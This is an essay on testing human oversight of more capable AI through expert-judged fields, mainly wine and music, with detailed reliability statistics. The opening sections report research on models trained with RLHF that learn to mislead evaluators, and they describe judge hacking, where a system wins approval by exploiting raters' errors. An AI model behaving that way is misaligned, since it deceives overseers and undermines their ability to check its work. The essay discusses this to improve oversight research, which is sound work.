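# Wine, Music, Chess and Literature as Tests of Human Oversight of More Capable AI

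## Testing oversight where laypeople cannot judge and experts can

Scalable oversight is a family of methods for supervising AI systems whose work the supervisor cannot reliably judge unaided. Developers need it because of how they train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's outputs, and developers train a second model (the reward model) to predict those ratings, then adjust the first model until its outputs score well. This rewards whatever the raters approve of. Approval should rise with quality if the raters can tell good work from bad, but otherwise the model can raise its score with work that only looks good.

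*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) compared a language model before and after RLHF, counting how often human evaluators approved of its outputs and how often the outputs were correct. Approval rose by 9.4% and 6.0% in two question-answering setups and by 14.3% in programming, while correctness barely changed. The evaluators also made more mistakes when judging the model's outputs after RLHF, and on question answering they more often marked wrong answers as correct with complete confidence. Training with a more accurate reward improved correctness and made the model mislead people far less often, so the problem seems to be the flawed reward rather than RLHF itself. Judge hacking is the name for learning to win approval by exploiting a judge's errors instead of by doing better work.

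The researchers could see this gap because they had the correct answers. A developer has no such answers when nobody can check the model's work. Expert judgment in wine, music, chess and literature might serve as a substitute. Trained judges in these fields say they notice differences in quality that most people miss. If they do, an experimenter can have laypeople supervise a capable model and then ask the trained judges how well the supervision worked.

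### Sandwiching

Ajeya Cotra, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, proposed this kind of experiment in 2021 and named it sandwiching. The experimenter picks a task at which a model can outdo one group of people, but a more skilled group can outdo the model. The less skilled group then tries to get good work out of the model without asking the experts. They may split the problem into pieces, question the model, or train other models to help them. Cotra's examples include people who cannot program supervising a coding model, and people who know only one of two languages supervising a translation between them.

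Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, turned the proposal into a research design. They call a model capable of a task if some modest intervention, such as further training on good examples, gets it to perform well. They call it misaligned if it is capable in this sense but performs badly when simply asked. The non-experts therefore try to draw out an ability that the model already has. In an inner loop, they try one approach after another until they are convinced that the model performs well. The experts then compare the result with what the same model does under their own careful supervision. In an outer loop, the researchers revise the oversight method and repeat the process.

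*Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies the design to users without software expertise who want a model to write a specification for them. It measures a method by the gap between what non-expert and expert supervision achieve. A method that closed the gap entirely would make the experts unnecessary. The eventual, stricter aim is for the inner loop to succeed on the first attempt without an expert verdict to correct it, because nobody could give that verdict for a model better than every human.

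Bowman and colleagues extend the ban on expert help to anything the experts have already written. In a wine experiment, laypeople could not consult a tasting guide, and in a poetry experiment they could not look up what critics had said about the poem. Giving them a rubric drawn up by professionals would also break the ban, because experts would then be helping the laypeople whose oversight is being tested.

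The 2022 paper also reported a first trial, with two simplifications. Participants could talk to the model but not retrain it, and published answer keys stood in for live experts. One task used MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions running from high-school to professional level. The other used QuALITY, a set of reading-comprehension questions about stories of roughly 5,000 words, with a five-minute limit so that nobody could read the whole story. The assistant was a 52-billion-parameter chat model, weak by current standards. Each task had five hired participants and 100 questions per condition. Accuracy in per cent was as follows:

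| | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| Model alone, plain question | 57.2 | 59.2 |
| Model alone, best prompting method | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| One person with the model | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| Four people with the model, weighted vote | 78.0 | 86.0 |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0 | 93.5 |

People working with the model scored higher than either they or the model did alone, beating the model's best score by about ten points. They still scored lower than the experts. Several features of the trial made the method look better, or at least made the result harder to interpret. Participants saw the correct answer after each question, which a supervisor of a superhuman system never would. The researchers also excluded one participant per task who had done too well alone (84% on MMLU, 89% on QuALITY), because a layperson who outperforms the model is not overseeing a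 more capable system. The group vote was also overconfident on MMLU, where only 81% of the answers given its maximum confidence of 99% were right.

Participants wrote in their notes that the assistant was useful for facts in a story but much less useful for interpretation, where it tended to invent things or rely on thin evidence from the text.

Later research has made the 2022 gains look less general. *READY or Not* (2026), a paper on deploying AI agents in companies, cites studies in which teams of humans and AI did not reliably outperform their stronger member. Results depended on the design of the interaction and the reviewer's expertise. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case, as of October 2026, of a frontier laboratory using scalable oversight protocols in production.

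### What a domain of taste has to offer

An exam comes with an answer key. A wine competition comes with verdicts, and somebody has to show that the verdicts deserve to be treated as one. An expert label is the verdict of one expert or a panel, used as the answer key. It can do that job if four things hold:

1. Experts repeat their own verdicts when they meet the same item again.
2. Experts agree with each other.
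3. Unaided laypeople do markedly worse than experts at reaching the expert verdict.
4. The expert verdict tracks something beyond shared fashion.

The first step is to have experts judge the same items more than once, to measure how consistent they are. If a judge gives a wine a gold medal in the morning and nothing in the afternoon, no layperson can reliably match that judge's verdicts under any oversight method, because the judge cannot reproduce them either. Such noise in the expert labels limits how high any score in the experiment can be.

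Judges might also be perfectly consistent in their own ratings and still disagree with each other. Each judge then provides a different answer key, and a layperson who matches one of them has learned that judge's preferences. This is little evidence that the layperson can recognize good work.

The gap between laypeople and experts leaves room for an oversight method to help, and the two participants whom Bowman and colleagues excluded show what happens without it. How laypeople go wrong also matters. If they guess, their errors scatter and partly cancel when an experimenter pools many judgments. Pooling doesn't correct a shared preference that runs against the experts', say for sweeter wine or plainer rhymes, so training a model on those judgments consistently rewards the wrong outputs. A shared preference is probably more useful than guessing for a study of judge hacking.

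Fashion among experts is hard to distinguish from expertise. Suppose that all the judges in a region trained at the same school and sincerely prefer heavily oaked wine. Each judge would be consistent, and they would agree with each other and differ from the public. Laypeople who learned to reproduce their verdicts would have learned the school's preferences. Such verdicts can still show whether a method conveys a hidden standard to people who lack it. But the experiment was supposed to stand in for cases where the quality of the work doesn't depend on what anyone has been taught to say about it.

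### The key in the cask

In 1757 the Scottish philosopher David Hume asked, in *Of the Standard of Taste*, how one person's taste could be better than another's if beauty lies in the observer's feeling. He borrowed a story from *Don Quixote* in which Sancho Panza boasts that two of his kinsmen once gave their opinion of a large cask of wine. One called it good apart from a slight taste of leather, and the other called it good apart from a taste of iron. Everyone laughed at them. Then someone emptied the cask and found an old key tied to a leather thong at the bottom.

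The tasters in Hume's story can be checked against each other or against what is in the cask, and the two checks give different results. The kinsmen would have done poorly if judged only by agreement, at least on the wine's faults, because each named one that the other had missed. Laughing at them was reasonable on the evidence available. The key in the cask then showed that both men were right, and it could do so because it did not depend on anyone's taste. Hume adds that the kinsmen's taste would have been just as fine if the cask had stayed full, though they would have found it harder to convince the bystanders. So the key is evidence of their skill, but a lack of such evidence would not have shown that they were unskilled.

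The key proves that the kinsmen detected iron and leather, but not that iron and leather make a wine worse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume’s Aesthetics* draws a possible rule of taste from the story, that such an aftertaste reduces the pleasure of an otherwise good wine. It observes that knowing the rule would not by itself produce the feeling, so someone still has to taste the wine and dislike it. A physical check can therefore confirm what an expert perceived, but not the expert's evaluation of it. Domains differ a good deal in how many such checks they offer. Anyone can play out the consequences of a chess move on the board, but very little in a sonnet can be tested that way.

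For the evaluative part, Hume relies on the joint verdict of good critics, who combine strong sense with delicate feeling, practice, wide comparison and freedom from prejudice. The old objection is that this is circular, because good art is what good critics endorse and good critics are those who endorse good art. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, more recent readers see a regress instead. One can identify critics by Hume's five qualities, but deciding whether a critic's feeling is delicate enough or the comparisons apt requires further evaluation. An experimenter recruiting a panel has the same problem. If the experimenter chooses judges because they agree with an established verdict, their consensus is guaranteed and proves nothing. The experimenter has to choose them on other grounds, such as training or success at detecting planted differences.

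Hume also partly answers the concern that critics' verdicts reflect fashion. He says prejudice or authority may make a bad poet popular for a time, but the same Homer who pleased Athens and Rome still pleased Paris and London two thousand years later. On this reading, the standard is the agreement of qualified judges across periods and cultures, which a single generation of critics cannot supply. This suggests testing whether judges from a different country or school reach the same verdicts. Agreement across periods cannot yet be tested for a poem that a model has just written.

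Even so, Hume does not expect unanimity. A reader may prefer Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and perhaps Tacitus at fifty, without being at fault. Interpreters dispute whether his true critics are ideal figures who never disagree or real people who sometimes do. An experiment can only recruit real people, so its experts may disagree somewhat even if there is a standard of taste. How much they disagree will depend on which works they compare. Hume thought it absurd to rank John Ogilby, a minor poet and translator, with Milton, but he allowed that tastes may seem equal when works are close in merit.

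Hume also observed that many people, left to themselves, perceive beauty only faintly, yet are "capable of relishing any fine stroke, which is pointed out to them." Debate, a form of assisted oversight in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers before a less capable judge, relies on something similar. But the same people may also relish a stroke that is not fine if someone points it out skilfully enough.

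### Measuring agreement

Self-consistency is how closely one judge's repeated verdicts on the same item agree, while consensus is how closely different judges' verdicts on it agree. Suppose a judge tastes 20 unlabelled wines twice, deciding each time whether each wine deserves a medal. If 16 of the 20 decisions match, the judge's self-consistency is 80%. If a second judge tastes the same wines and matches the first on 14, their consensus is 70%. *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* (Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix, 2025) draws this distinction for medical examinations and applies the same formulas to both.

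Raw percentages mislead because two people tossing coins also agree half the time. Kappa (κ) corrects for this:

κ = (p − c) / (1 − c)

Here p is the observed share of agreement and c is the share expected by chance. A κ of 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance level, and negative values mean less agreement than chance. For a balanced two-way choice, such as picking the better of two poems, c is 0.5 and the formula reduces to κ = 2p − 1. Agreement of 70.5% then gives κ = 0.41, and agreement of 54% gives κ = 0.08. On a widely used scale of verbal labels, 0.41 counts as "moderate" and 0.08 as "slight". *Classification and treatment of proximal humerus fractures*, a medical study that uses the scale, acknowledges that the boundaries between labels are arbitrary.

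Chance agreement rises when one verdict is much more common than the other. If two judges each reject 8 wines in 100 at random, both accept a given wine with probability 0.92 × 0.92 and both reject it with probability 0.08 × 0.08, so they agree about 85% of the time even though their κ is zero. The same 85% agreement can also reflect real skill. In a made-up example from Vanbelle and colleagues, two obstetricians classify 20 fetal heart traces as normal or abnormal. They agree on 17 traces, and one calls 30% of the traces abnormal while the other calls 45% abnormal. Chance agreement is 0.30 × 0.45 + 0.70 × 0.55 = 0.52, so κ = (0.85 − 0.52) / 0.48 = 0.69.

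The example also shows how much one judge can affect measured agreement. Among five obstetricians, pairs agree on 73% of the traces on average, and κ is 0.45. One of the five calls traces abnormal far more often than the rest. Without that person, agreement rises to 88% and κ to 0.75. An organizer who drops the dissenting judge without saying so will report much higher agreement, but may have removed the only one who noticed a real problem. With so few traces, the figures are also very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval around the κ of 0.45 runs from 0.22 to 0.67.

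For numerical scores the usual measure is the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), the share of variation in ratings that comes from the items rather than from the judges or noise. In the simplest version, which *Bias-corrected estimator for intraclass correlation coefficient* sets out, each score is an overall mean plus a contribution from the item plus an error, and

ICC = item variance / (item variance + error variance)

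If the underlying quality of a set of wines has a standard deviation of 3 points, and the judges' errors also have a standard deviation of 3 points, the ICC is 9 / (9 + 9) = 0.5. If the same judges make errors of the same size on wines whose quality has a standard deviation of only 1 point, the ICC falls to 1 / (1 + 9) = 0.1. *We need to talk about reliability* explains that even a very accurate measure cannot usefully separate items that are almost identical. Hume made much the same point when he contrasted comparing Milton with Ogilby and comparing near equals. Because a low ICC may mean either poor judges or a narrow range of quality, one should look at the spread of the items before concluding that the judges are poor.

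An intraclass correlation (ICC) can measure either consistency or absolute agreement between judges. If one judge gives three wines 80, 85 and 90 and another gives them 85, 90 and 95, they agree on the ranking and on the gaps between wines, so the ICC for consistency is 1. The ICC for absolute agreement is 0.67 because it also takes into account the constant five-point difference between the judges. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, treat a consistency value above the absolute one as a sign of systematic bias between judges. Such bias does little harm in an experiment that asks only which of two items is better, but it matters when a fixed score decides who gets a medal.

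A panel is usually more reliable than its members, because their separate errors partly cancel. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of k judges when a single judge has reliability r:

reliability of the panel = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

In *How well do large language models answer postoperative lumbar fusion questions?*, three raters scored AI answers to questions about spinal surgery. For overall quality, a single rater had an ICC of 0.524. The Spearman-Brown formula gives (3 × 0.524) / (1 + 2 × 0.524) = 1.572 / 2.048 = 0.768 for the average of three, which matches the value the study reports. For relevance, the ICC was only 0.154 for a single rater and 0.353 for the average of three. Larger panels can make up for unreliable individual raters, but they may need many people. In *Better Together*, where raters scored the quality of written intelligence reports, the average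 ICC rose from 0.498 with two raters to 0.608 with three and 0.897 with fifteen. If a single judge has a reliability of 0.3, it takes 21 judges to reach 0.9.

The formula assumes that each new judge is as good as the existing ones and makes independent errors. It also assumes that more judges can be found. *A standard for test reliability in group research* (Ellis, 2012) gives the example of parents rating their child, where no more parents can be recruited. Expert judges in a small field may be nearly as scarce. Averaging also doesn't remove an error that the whole panel shares. If the judges all follow the same fashion, the formula counts their similar ratings as agreement about the items.

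A reliable average can hide a split among the judges. Ellis describes a test in which half the questions measure one trait and half measure an unrelated one. Its reliability is 0.35 with four questions and 0.80 with twenty, although the questions are no more consistent with each other. The same arithmetic applies to a panel of twenty judges, ten who care about originality and ten who care about polish. Twenty new judges from the same two camps would produce much the same average, even if no one in either camp shares the blended opinion.

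## Wine competitions: how well judges agree with themselves and each other

Wine is convenient for applying these measures because an organizer can pour the same wine twice without telling the judges. It also provides plenty of verdicts, with at least 600 competitions each year according to *Quality Certification under Uncertainty* (De Nicolò and Dubois, 2025). In a typical competition, wine professionals taste without seeing the labels and each score every wine out of 100. A wine wins a medal if its combined score is high enough.

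### Meeting the same wine again

Robert Hodgson, a winery owner who had taught oceanography and statistics, tested the judges at the California State Fair from 2005 to 2008. *An Examination of Judge Reliability at a major U.S. Wine Competition* (Hodgson, 2008) reports that each panel of four expert judges received a flight (a series of wines tasted together) of 30 wines, which included unmarked triplicates (three samples poured from the same bottle). Between 65 and 70 judges took the test each year. About 10% of them scored the identical samples within one medal group. Another 10% sometimes gave the same wine scores ranging from bronze to gold.

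Most judges fell between these extremes. The writer and psychiatrist Scott Alexander, in *Is Wine Fake?* (2022), says that two scores for the same wine differ by about four points on average, roughly the difference between a weak silver medal and a strong one. Most wines in these competitions score between 80 and 100.

Errors of about this size can easily move a wine from one medal to another. Suppose a medal covers a band of five points, and a judge's scores for one wine vary around their usual value with a standard deviation of 3 points. If the usual value is in the middle of the band, each score has about a 60% chance of falling within it, and three scores have only about a 21% chance of all doing so. A judge with this moderate level of noise will therefore usually fail to give the wine the same medal three times. An experimenter who wants an answer key should use the scores rather than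 the medals.

Hodgson also found that judges were more consistent about wines they disliked than about wines they liked. An analysis of variance, which separates score differences due to the wines from those due to other causes, showed that awards were based on wine quality alone in only about half of the panels.

Wine scores contain less information than a 100-point scale implies. *Stochastic error and biases remain in blind wine ratings* (Bodington, 2023) reviews an analysis of 8,400 ratings from a competition where bronze, silver and gold began at 80, 85 and 90 points. Scores clustered just below those thresholds. Perhaps some judges first decided that a wine didn't deserve the next medal and then picked a number to match.

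Australian tasters did somewhat better in a larger study. *Evaluation of the consistency of wine quality assessments from expert wine tasters* (Gawel and Godden, 2008) uses 15 years of scores from 571 people who took an advanced tasting course. Three quarters were winemakers, and most of the others were wine traders or researchers. The tasters knew that the course was assessing them, but not which wines in the large flights were duplicates. They scored overall quality on a 20-point scale and could weigh its aspects as they liked.

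For two thirds of the tasters, first scores for red wines predicted second scores to a statistically significant degree, but this was true of only half the tasters for whites. This is a weak test, since a significant correlation only shows that a taster did better than chance. Results were better on other measures. Most tasters' two scores for a wine were close together, and the share of wines they put in the same quality category both times ranged from moderate to very high. Most tasters also spread their scores widely, so this consistency did not come from giving every wine much the same score.

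Pooling three tasters' scores made the results more consistent for red wines, but the gain for whites was less clear. Gawel and Godden suspect that tasters judged a red wine's quality partly by the depth of its colour. If so, some of the extra consistency on reds came from looking at the wine, and tasters who all rely on colour will make the same mistakes when it is misleading.

*Rate the Raters* (Bodington, 2021) measured consensus among 54 judges rating 2,811 wines under ordinary competition conditions. Most judges' ratings correlated strongly and positively with their colleagues' ratings, but about 10% of judges gave ratings that looked no different from random numbers. In Bodington's review, which uses data from the 2019 State Fair, most correlations between pairs of judges lie between 0.3 and 0.7. The review also notes that expert judgment is noisy in other fields, including medical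 diagnosis, fingerprint matching and criminal sentencing.

### From one competition to the next

If four judges' scores correlate at 0.5 with each other, the Spearman-Brown formula gives their average a reliability of 0.8. A wine that wins gold from one such panel should then have a good chance of doing well with another. Hodgson (2009) tested this in *An Analysis of the Concordance Among 13 U.S. Wine Competitions*, using results for more than 4,000 wines. Of the 2,440 wines entered in more than three of the competitions, 47% won at least one gold medal, but 84% of those gold medallists received no award in at least one other competition.

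The 84% figure makes the judging look more inconsistent than it is, because a wine entered in many competitions has many chances to win no medal. If a good wine has a 30% chance of winning no medal in each competition, the chance that this happens at least once in five further competitions is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. Hodgson's finding that golds were statistically independent is more telling. If some of the wines were recognizably better than the rest, a gold in one competition should have made a gold in another more likely, but it did not.

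Judges on the same panel agree moderately while separate competitions hardly agree at all, possibly because panel members share errors as well as perceptions. They taste from the same bottle, at the same temperature and after the same length of exposure to air. If they also taste in the same order, a sharp dry wine may refresh all of them after several sweet ones. If they do share errors, their agreement overstates how well a new panel would reproduce the result.

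Wineries also choose what to enter, presumably leaving out their worst wines, and a narrow range of quality lowers any correlation. A winery may also send different wine to different competitions under the same label. Hodgson told the Los Angeles Times, in *Findings of wine contest study hard for critics to swallow*, that either the samples were not uniform or the judges were "simply unreliable instruments for assessing quality."

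Competitions also have different rules for awarding medals. According to De Nicolò and Dubois, 90 points earns a gold at Mundus Vini in Germany but a silver at the Decanter World Wine Awards in Britain. Among the five largest international competitions, the share of entries that win some medal ranges from 30% to 83%. These differences make medals hard to compare, but they don't explain why winning gold at one competition is independent of winning gold at another, because a strict competition and a lenient one could still agree on which wines are better.

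Two of the five competitions follow international rules under which organizers discard any score more than seven points from the panel's average, which makes the judges appear to agree more than they did. In two others, judges settle scores through discussion, so the final scores are no longer independent opinions. An experimenter who wanted to use the verdicts as expert labels would need every judge's original score, recorded before any discussion.

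De Nicolò and Dubois propose a correction that would help here too. They first rescale each judge's scores to the same average and spread, so that a harsh judge counts the same as a generous one. They then group the wines into classes that differ by more than the noise in the scores, and treat wines in the same class as equal. In data from one competition, this made a wine's score depend less on which jury tasted it, but the method cannot make judges agree on how to rank the wines.

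### Naming a wine and ranking it

The evidence that wine tasters have real skill comes mostly from their ability to identify wines blind. Alexander writes that candidates in the Master Sommelier examination taste six wines blind and must name the grape, vintage and place of origin as precisely as they can. About 92% fail. The examiners have never released detailed results to journalists or scientists, so the better evidence comes from a blind-tasting match between Oxford and Cambridge students in February 2017. The top scorers correctly named the grape and country of four of the six wines. Someone guessing only the grape, at random from 20 equally likely options, would get at least four of six right about once in 12,000 attempts.

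Two other results from the match also suggest skill rather than luck. Tasters who did well on the red wines tended to do well on the whites, and most of them failed on the same wines, presumably the hard ones. Hunt (2013), in *Are wine tasters idiots?*, calls the tasting exams that many professionals have passed "unflukeable". Hunt holds the Master of Wine qualification and is hardly neutral, but the arithmetic supports the claim.

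Wine writing tends to obscure the limits of this skill. *Wine psychology* (Spence, 2020) describes a test in which 15 tasters, four of them experts, drank seven sparkling wines from black glasses and estimated the share of white grapes in each. None judged it correctly. In another test, 87 tasters tried to distinguish three single-variety wines from three half-and-half blends of the same wines. Novices, intermediates and experts all did no better than chance.

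Identification can also be too easy to separate experts from laypeople. In a study discussed in *Resolving the apparent paradox of multisensory expertise* (Bortolotti, Palumbo and colleagues, 2026), novices sorted red from white wines by smell alone as well as experts did, and both groups had trouble with rosé. An oversight experiment needs a task of intermediate difficulty, such as naming the grape in a wine made from one common variety.

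Spence finds little published evidence that training lowers the concentration at which a taster first notices an aroma. Tasters mainly get better at naming and categorizing what they smell. By contrast, Hong (2025), in *How we learn to like*, credits trained wine experts with superior detection as well as differentiation and identification. Both reviews agree that experts are better at categorizing smells, which is the skill an identification exam tests.

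Some of those categories have a chemical basis. In research that Alexander cites, experts rated wines as oakier when they contained more of certain compounds from oak barrels. In a different study, ordinary drinkers matched wines to their published tasting notes no better than chance. Alexander explains this by saying that experts can detect the notes and ordinary people cannot. That may well be right, but a proper comparison would give both groups the same task.

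Skill at identifying wines does not guarantee reliable rankings. A student who mistakes a Chenin Blanc for a Riesling can check the label and learn from the error, but a judge cannot look up whether a wine deserved 91 points. Competition entries may also be close in quality, while wines from different grapes often differ in several ways.

Experts may also perceive the same qualities but weigh them differently. Suppose two tasters both give wine A 9 for freshness and 5 for depth, and wine B 6 for freshness and 8 for depth. The taster who counts freshness double prefers A, by 23 points to 20, while the one who counts depth double prefers B, by 22 to 19. A single taster whose weights drift during a flight of 30 wines will also score inconsistently.

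Detecting faults probably lies between identification and ranking. In his talk *Observations on Wine Judging* (2019), Pooch Pucilowski, who ran the State Fair competition for 26 years, tells judges that faults are much easier to find than merits. He also says that giving a gold is the hardest thing a judge does. This fits Hodgson's finding that judges are more consistent about what they dislike, though a judge can dislike the same wine twice without detecting a particular fault.

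### Expectations and the dyed white wine

Even experienced tasters respond to what they believe they are drinking. In a 2014 experiment by Robert Ashton, which Bodington's review describes, judges rated New Jersey wines higher when told they came from California, and Californian wines lower when told they came from New Jersey. Other researchers put cheap wine in expensive bottles and expensive wine in cheap ones. According to Alexander, people who had completed a tasting course judged the wine by its label rather than its taste.

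Judges who can't see the label still have other cues. State Fair judges score on a form that lists the grape, vintage, alcohol and residual sugar, and Decanter's juries also know the price range. According to Bodington's review, nobody has tested whether the details on the State Fair form change the ratings. The order of tasting matters too, and in one study knowledgeable tasters were more likely than others to favour a wine because it came first or last.

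The best-known story about wine and expectations is largely wrong. In it, Frédéric Brochet gives 54 experts a white wine and the same wine dyed red, and they fail to notice that the red is really a white. Bortolotti and colleagues checked the 2001 paper, which Brochet wrote with two colleagues, and found that the 54 tasters were undergraduates in a faculty of enology, the study of winemaking. Brochet's team did not measure the students' expertise or compare them with novices, and reported no statistical tests of the tasting results. The team also analysed the vocabulary of tasting notes published by four professionals, but those professionals did not take part in the tasting.

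The task also differed from the one in the story. As Alexander notes, nobody asked the students whether a wine was red or white. They were given a list of descriptive terms, some typical of red wine and some of white, and had to assign each term to one of the two glasses. A student who thought neither wine tasted red still had to put the red-wine terms somewhere, and the red-looking glass was the obvious place. The experiment shows that colour affects how students describe wine, but it cannot show that experts are unable to tell red from white.

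Wang and Spence later compared tasters with different levels of experience. They gave 168 people a white wine, a rosé, and the same white dyed to look like the rosé. Participants picked words for the smell and flavour of each. Experienced tasters' smell descriptions of the dyed white and the real rosé had a similarity of 0.89, compared with 0.59 for beginners. So colour seems to have misled the experienced tasters more than the beginners.

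Bortolotti and colleagues doubt that the evidence is strong enough to settle whether colour misleads experts more than beginners. Beginners described even the two undyed wines in much the same way, so they may simply have been bad at telling wines apart. In their reanalysis, the difference between experts and beginners in how far colour shifted their descriptions was 0.32, with a 95% interval from −0.04 to 0.64. They also suggest why experts could be both more skilled and easier to fool. The colour of ordinary wine carries information about its smell, so a taster who has learned the connection will do better with real wines and worse with dyed ones. An AI system rewarded for pleasing expert judges could exploit any such learned shortcut, and training the judges better might make this form of judge hacking worse.

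Until the 1970s, wine experts generally assumed that French wines were the best in the world. In 1976 the wine seller Steven Spurrier had leading French experts taste French and Californian wines blind, and Californian wines won among both the reds and the whites. The result shows that a whole profession can share a firm expectation that its own experts' blind scores fail to support, though one tasting by inconsistent judges can't establish that the Californian wines were better.

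### What laypeople like

*Do More Expensive Wines Taste Better?* (Goldstein, Almenberg and colleagues, 2008) analysed more than 6,000 blind tastings and found a small negative correlation between price and rating. People without wine training enjoyed expensive wines slightly less, while those with training showed no such pattern and may have preferred them. According to Alexander, experts rated a wine that cost ten times as much about seven points higher on a 100-point scale, but the effect fell just short of statistical significance.

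Price is only a rough substitute for expert opinion. *Crowdsourcing the assessment of wine quality* (Kopsacheilis, Analytis and colleagues, 2024) cites a meta-analysis that found an average correlation of 0.30 between price and rated quality. The paper also compares 39,035 ratings of 371 red Bordeaux wines by amateurs on the wine app Vivino with professional critics' scores for the same wines. The amateurs' average ratings correlated substantially with each critic's scores, though less than the critics' scores correlated with one another.

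Both groups' ratings also varied with the weather in the year the grapes grew, as research on vines would predict, which is some evidence that the ratings reflect more than fashion. But the Vivino users knew which wine they were drinking, and critics may know how the weather was in a given year, so reputation could have produced some of the agreement.

The remaining disagreement seems to arise partly because amateurs and critics were answering different questions. Amateurs rated how much they enjoyed the wine when they drank it, while critics tasted it from the barrel at six to eight months old and tried to judge how it would develop. A layperson who gives a harsh young wine a low score may be right about how pleasant it is to drink today. An experiment that counted that score as a failure to recognize quality would be measuring a misunderstanding of the instructions.

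Laypeople may sometimes share a preference that runs against the experts'. Hunt describes a survey at London tasting courses in which 80% of about 20,000 responses favoured a £4.99 Australian Chardonnay over a £19.99 white Burgundy. Because the survey compared only two wines, nobody can say what caused the preference. Hunt thinks people don't always want good wine, if "good" means rewarding to think and talk about. If Hunt is right, laypeople and experts disagree partly because they want different things from wine, and we shouldn't expect any amount of oversight assistance to remove that part of the disagreement.

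*Tastings at Tea Time* (Malkiel, 2024) describes 244 blind tastings in which a group of Princeton economists tried 1,708 wines over almost 40 years. After each tasting, the group tested statistically whether its members ranked the wines alike. With one exception, they could not find dependable differences, according to Axios' *Love is blind, especially when it comes to wine* (2025). Long practice alone evidently does not produce consensus.

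### Choosing a wine task for an oversight experiment

The quality scores that wine competitions now produce are a poor standard for checking answers. Many judges repeat their own scores only roughly, and a gold medal from one panel does not help predict the next panel's decision. Laypeople differ from experts mainly in which wines they enjoy. The best evidence that quality scores reflect something physical is that they are linked to weather, as are amateurs' ratings.

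Grape and origin make much better test questions, because the producer's records show the correct answer even when every judge is wrong. The experts are then no longer needed to supply the answers, and their results can show how well a trained person does on the same wines. The experimenter should first check that unaided laypeople do worse than the experts on those wines, because laypeople did as well as the experts when sorting red from white by smell.

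Experimenters have even more control if they add a known amount of an unpleasant-smelling compound to some glasses and ask tasters which ones contain it. The dose sets the difficulty, so a pilot study can look for a level that most experts notice and most laypeople miss. Like the key in Hume's cask, a planted fault tests only what people notice, and Pucilowski reminds judges that a drinker can learn about a fault and still like the wine.

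A language model can't taste wine, so in such an experiment it would need other data, most obviously chemical measurements. Two AI systems could receive the same laboratory analysis and argue over whether a glass contains the fault, while a layperson smells the wine and decides which system to believe. An expert's tasting notes on that glass would count as forbidden expert help.

An experimenter who still wants to study quality should select judges who score identical wines consistently, testing them with several sets of hidden repeats. Someone who chose at random between no medal, bronze, silver and gold would give three identical glasses the same verdict one time in 16, but would do so for three separate sets only one time in 4,096. The wines should differ widely in quality, and a second panel should taste them on another day, from other bottles and in another order. The answer key should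 include only wines that both panels clearly separate.

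## Music performance: expert panels and untrained listeners

Music has a practical advantage over wine as a test domain because every judge can hear the same recording, whereas two bottles of the same wine may differ. As with wine, an experimenter can measure only some of its qualities. A computer can check how far a singer strayed from the written notes, but no device can measure whether the singing was expressive.

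### How far trained judges agree

Ikeda, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a cognitive framework of expert singing-voice evaluation in bel canto pedagogy*, cite a study in which three experienced external evaluators marked 61 conservatoire recitals. The correlations between their marks averaged 0.50 and ranged from 0.33 to 0.65. Ikeda and colleagues say this accounts for only about a quarter of the variance. That figure is the square of the correlation, and it measures how well one evaluator's marks predict another's. If the evaluators are equally good and make independent errors, the share of variation in marks that comes from differences between the recitals is the correlation itself, or about half. The average of three such evaluators' marks would have a reliability of 0.75.

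The 2026 study itself concerns bel canto, an Italian tradition of classical singing. Four professional singers, each with at least 24 years of teaching experience, heard 20 sopranos sing one word from an Italian song, first on entering university and again two years later. They rated each student's development as 0 (none), 1 (some) or 2 (substantial). A single rater had an ICC of 0.404, and the panel of four had an ICC of 0.731. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the same value for the panel:

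(4 × 0.404) / (1 + 3 × 0.404) = 1.616 / 2.212 = 0.731

The match follows algebraically because both ICCs come from the same 80 ratings. It doesn't show that four other teachers would reach the same verdicts. The panel's ICC is also uncertain because there were only 20 students, and its 95% interval runs from 0.49 to 0.85. One student received a 2 from one teacher and a 0 from the other three.

The four teachers had already worked together to agree on a vocabulary for describing progress and to choose a recording of a professional singer as a realistic model for students. One might expect this to bring their ratings closer together. The researchers also compared the ratings with two acoustic measures of the frequency band associated with the carrying power of trained voices. For each measure, they checked whether the student had moved closer to the recording. Six students had moved away from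 it on both measures, yet all six received high median ratings of 1.5 or 2. Of the nine who had moved closer on both, three received a median of 0. Closeness to the recording on these measures therefore could not replace the teachers' ratings.

Written criteria do not guarantee agreement either. In *(Dis)agreement on Sight-Singing Assessment of Undergraduate Musicians* (Bortz, Germano and Cogo-Moreira, 2018), three music professors at a Brazilian university assessed recordings of 50 students singing unfamiliar melodies from a score, using a five-point scale with a description for each level. Average weighted kappa, a version of κ that counts near misses as partial agreement, was 0.30 for intonation, 0.49 for tonal sense and memory, 0.22 for rhythm and 0.24 for fluency. The researchers had expected trouble only with fluency. Agreement rose to 0.64 when the students sang single intervals (the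 distance between two notes). The narrower question probably helped, though the interval scale also had only three points.

These studies compare judges with one another, and Ikeda and colleagues recorded no more than one rating per person for each pair of recordings. *The Repeated Recording Illusion* (Anglada-Tort and Müllensiefen, 2017) provides some indirect evidence about self-consistency. In this illusion, listeners who expect several performances hear one recording repeatedly and believe that the performances differ. According to Goldsmiths' *Famous name makes same recording sound better*, over 80% of callers in a 1977 experiment reported differences between three playings of one recording. In the 2017 study, most listeners also reported differences, and trained musicians were no less likely to do so. These results don't show how much a juror's score would change on a second hearing,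 because people who expect different performances will listen for differences, but they are a good reason to include hidden repeats when testing judges.

### Juries at international competitions

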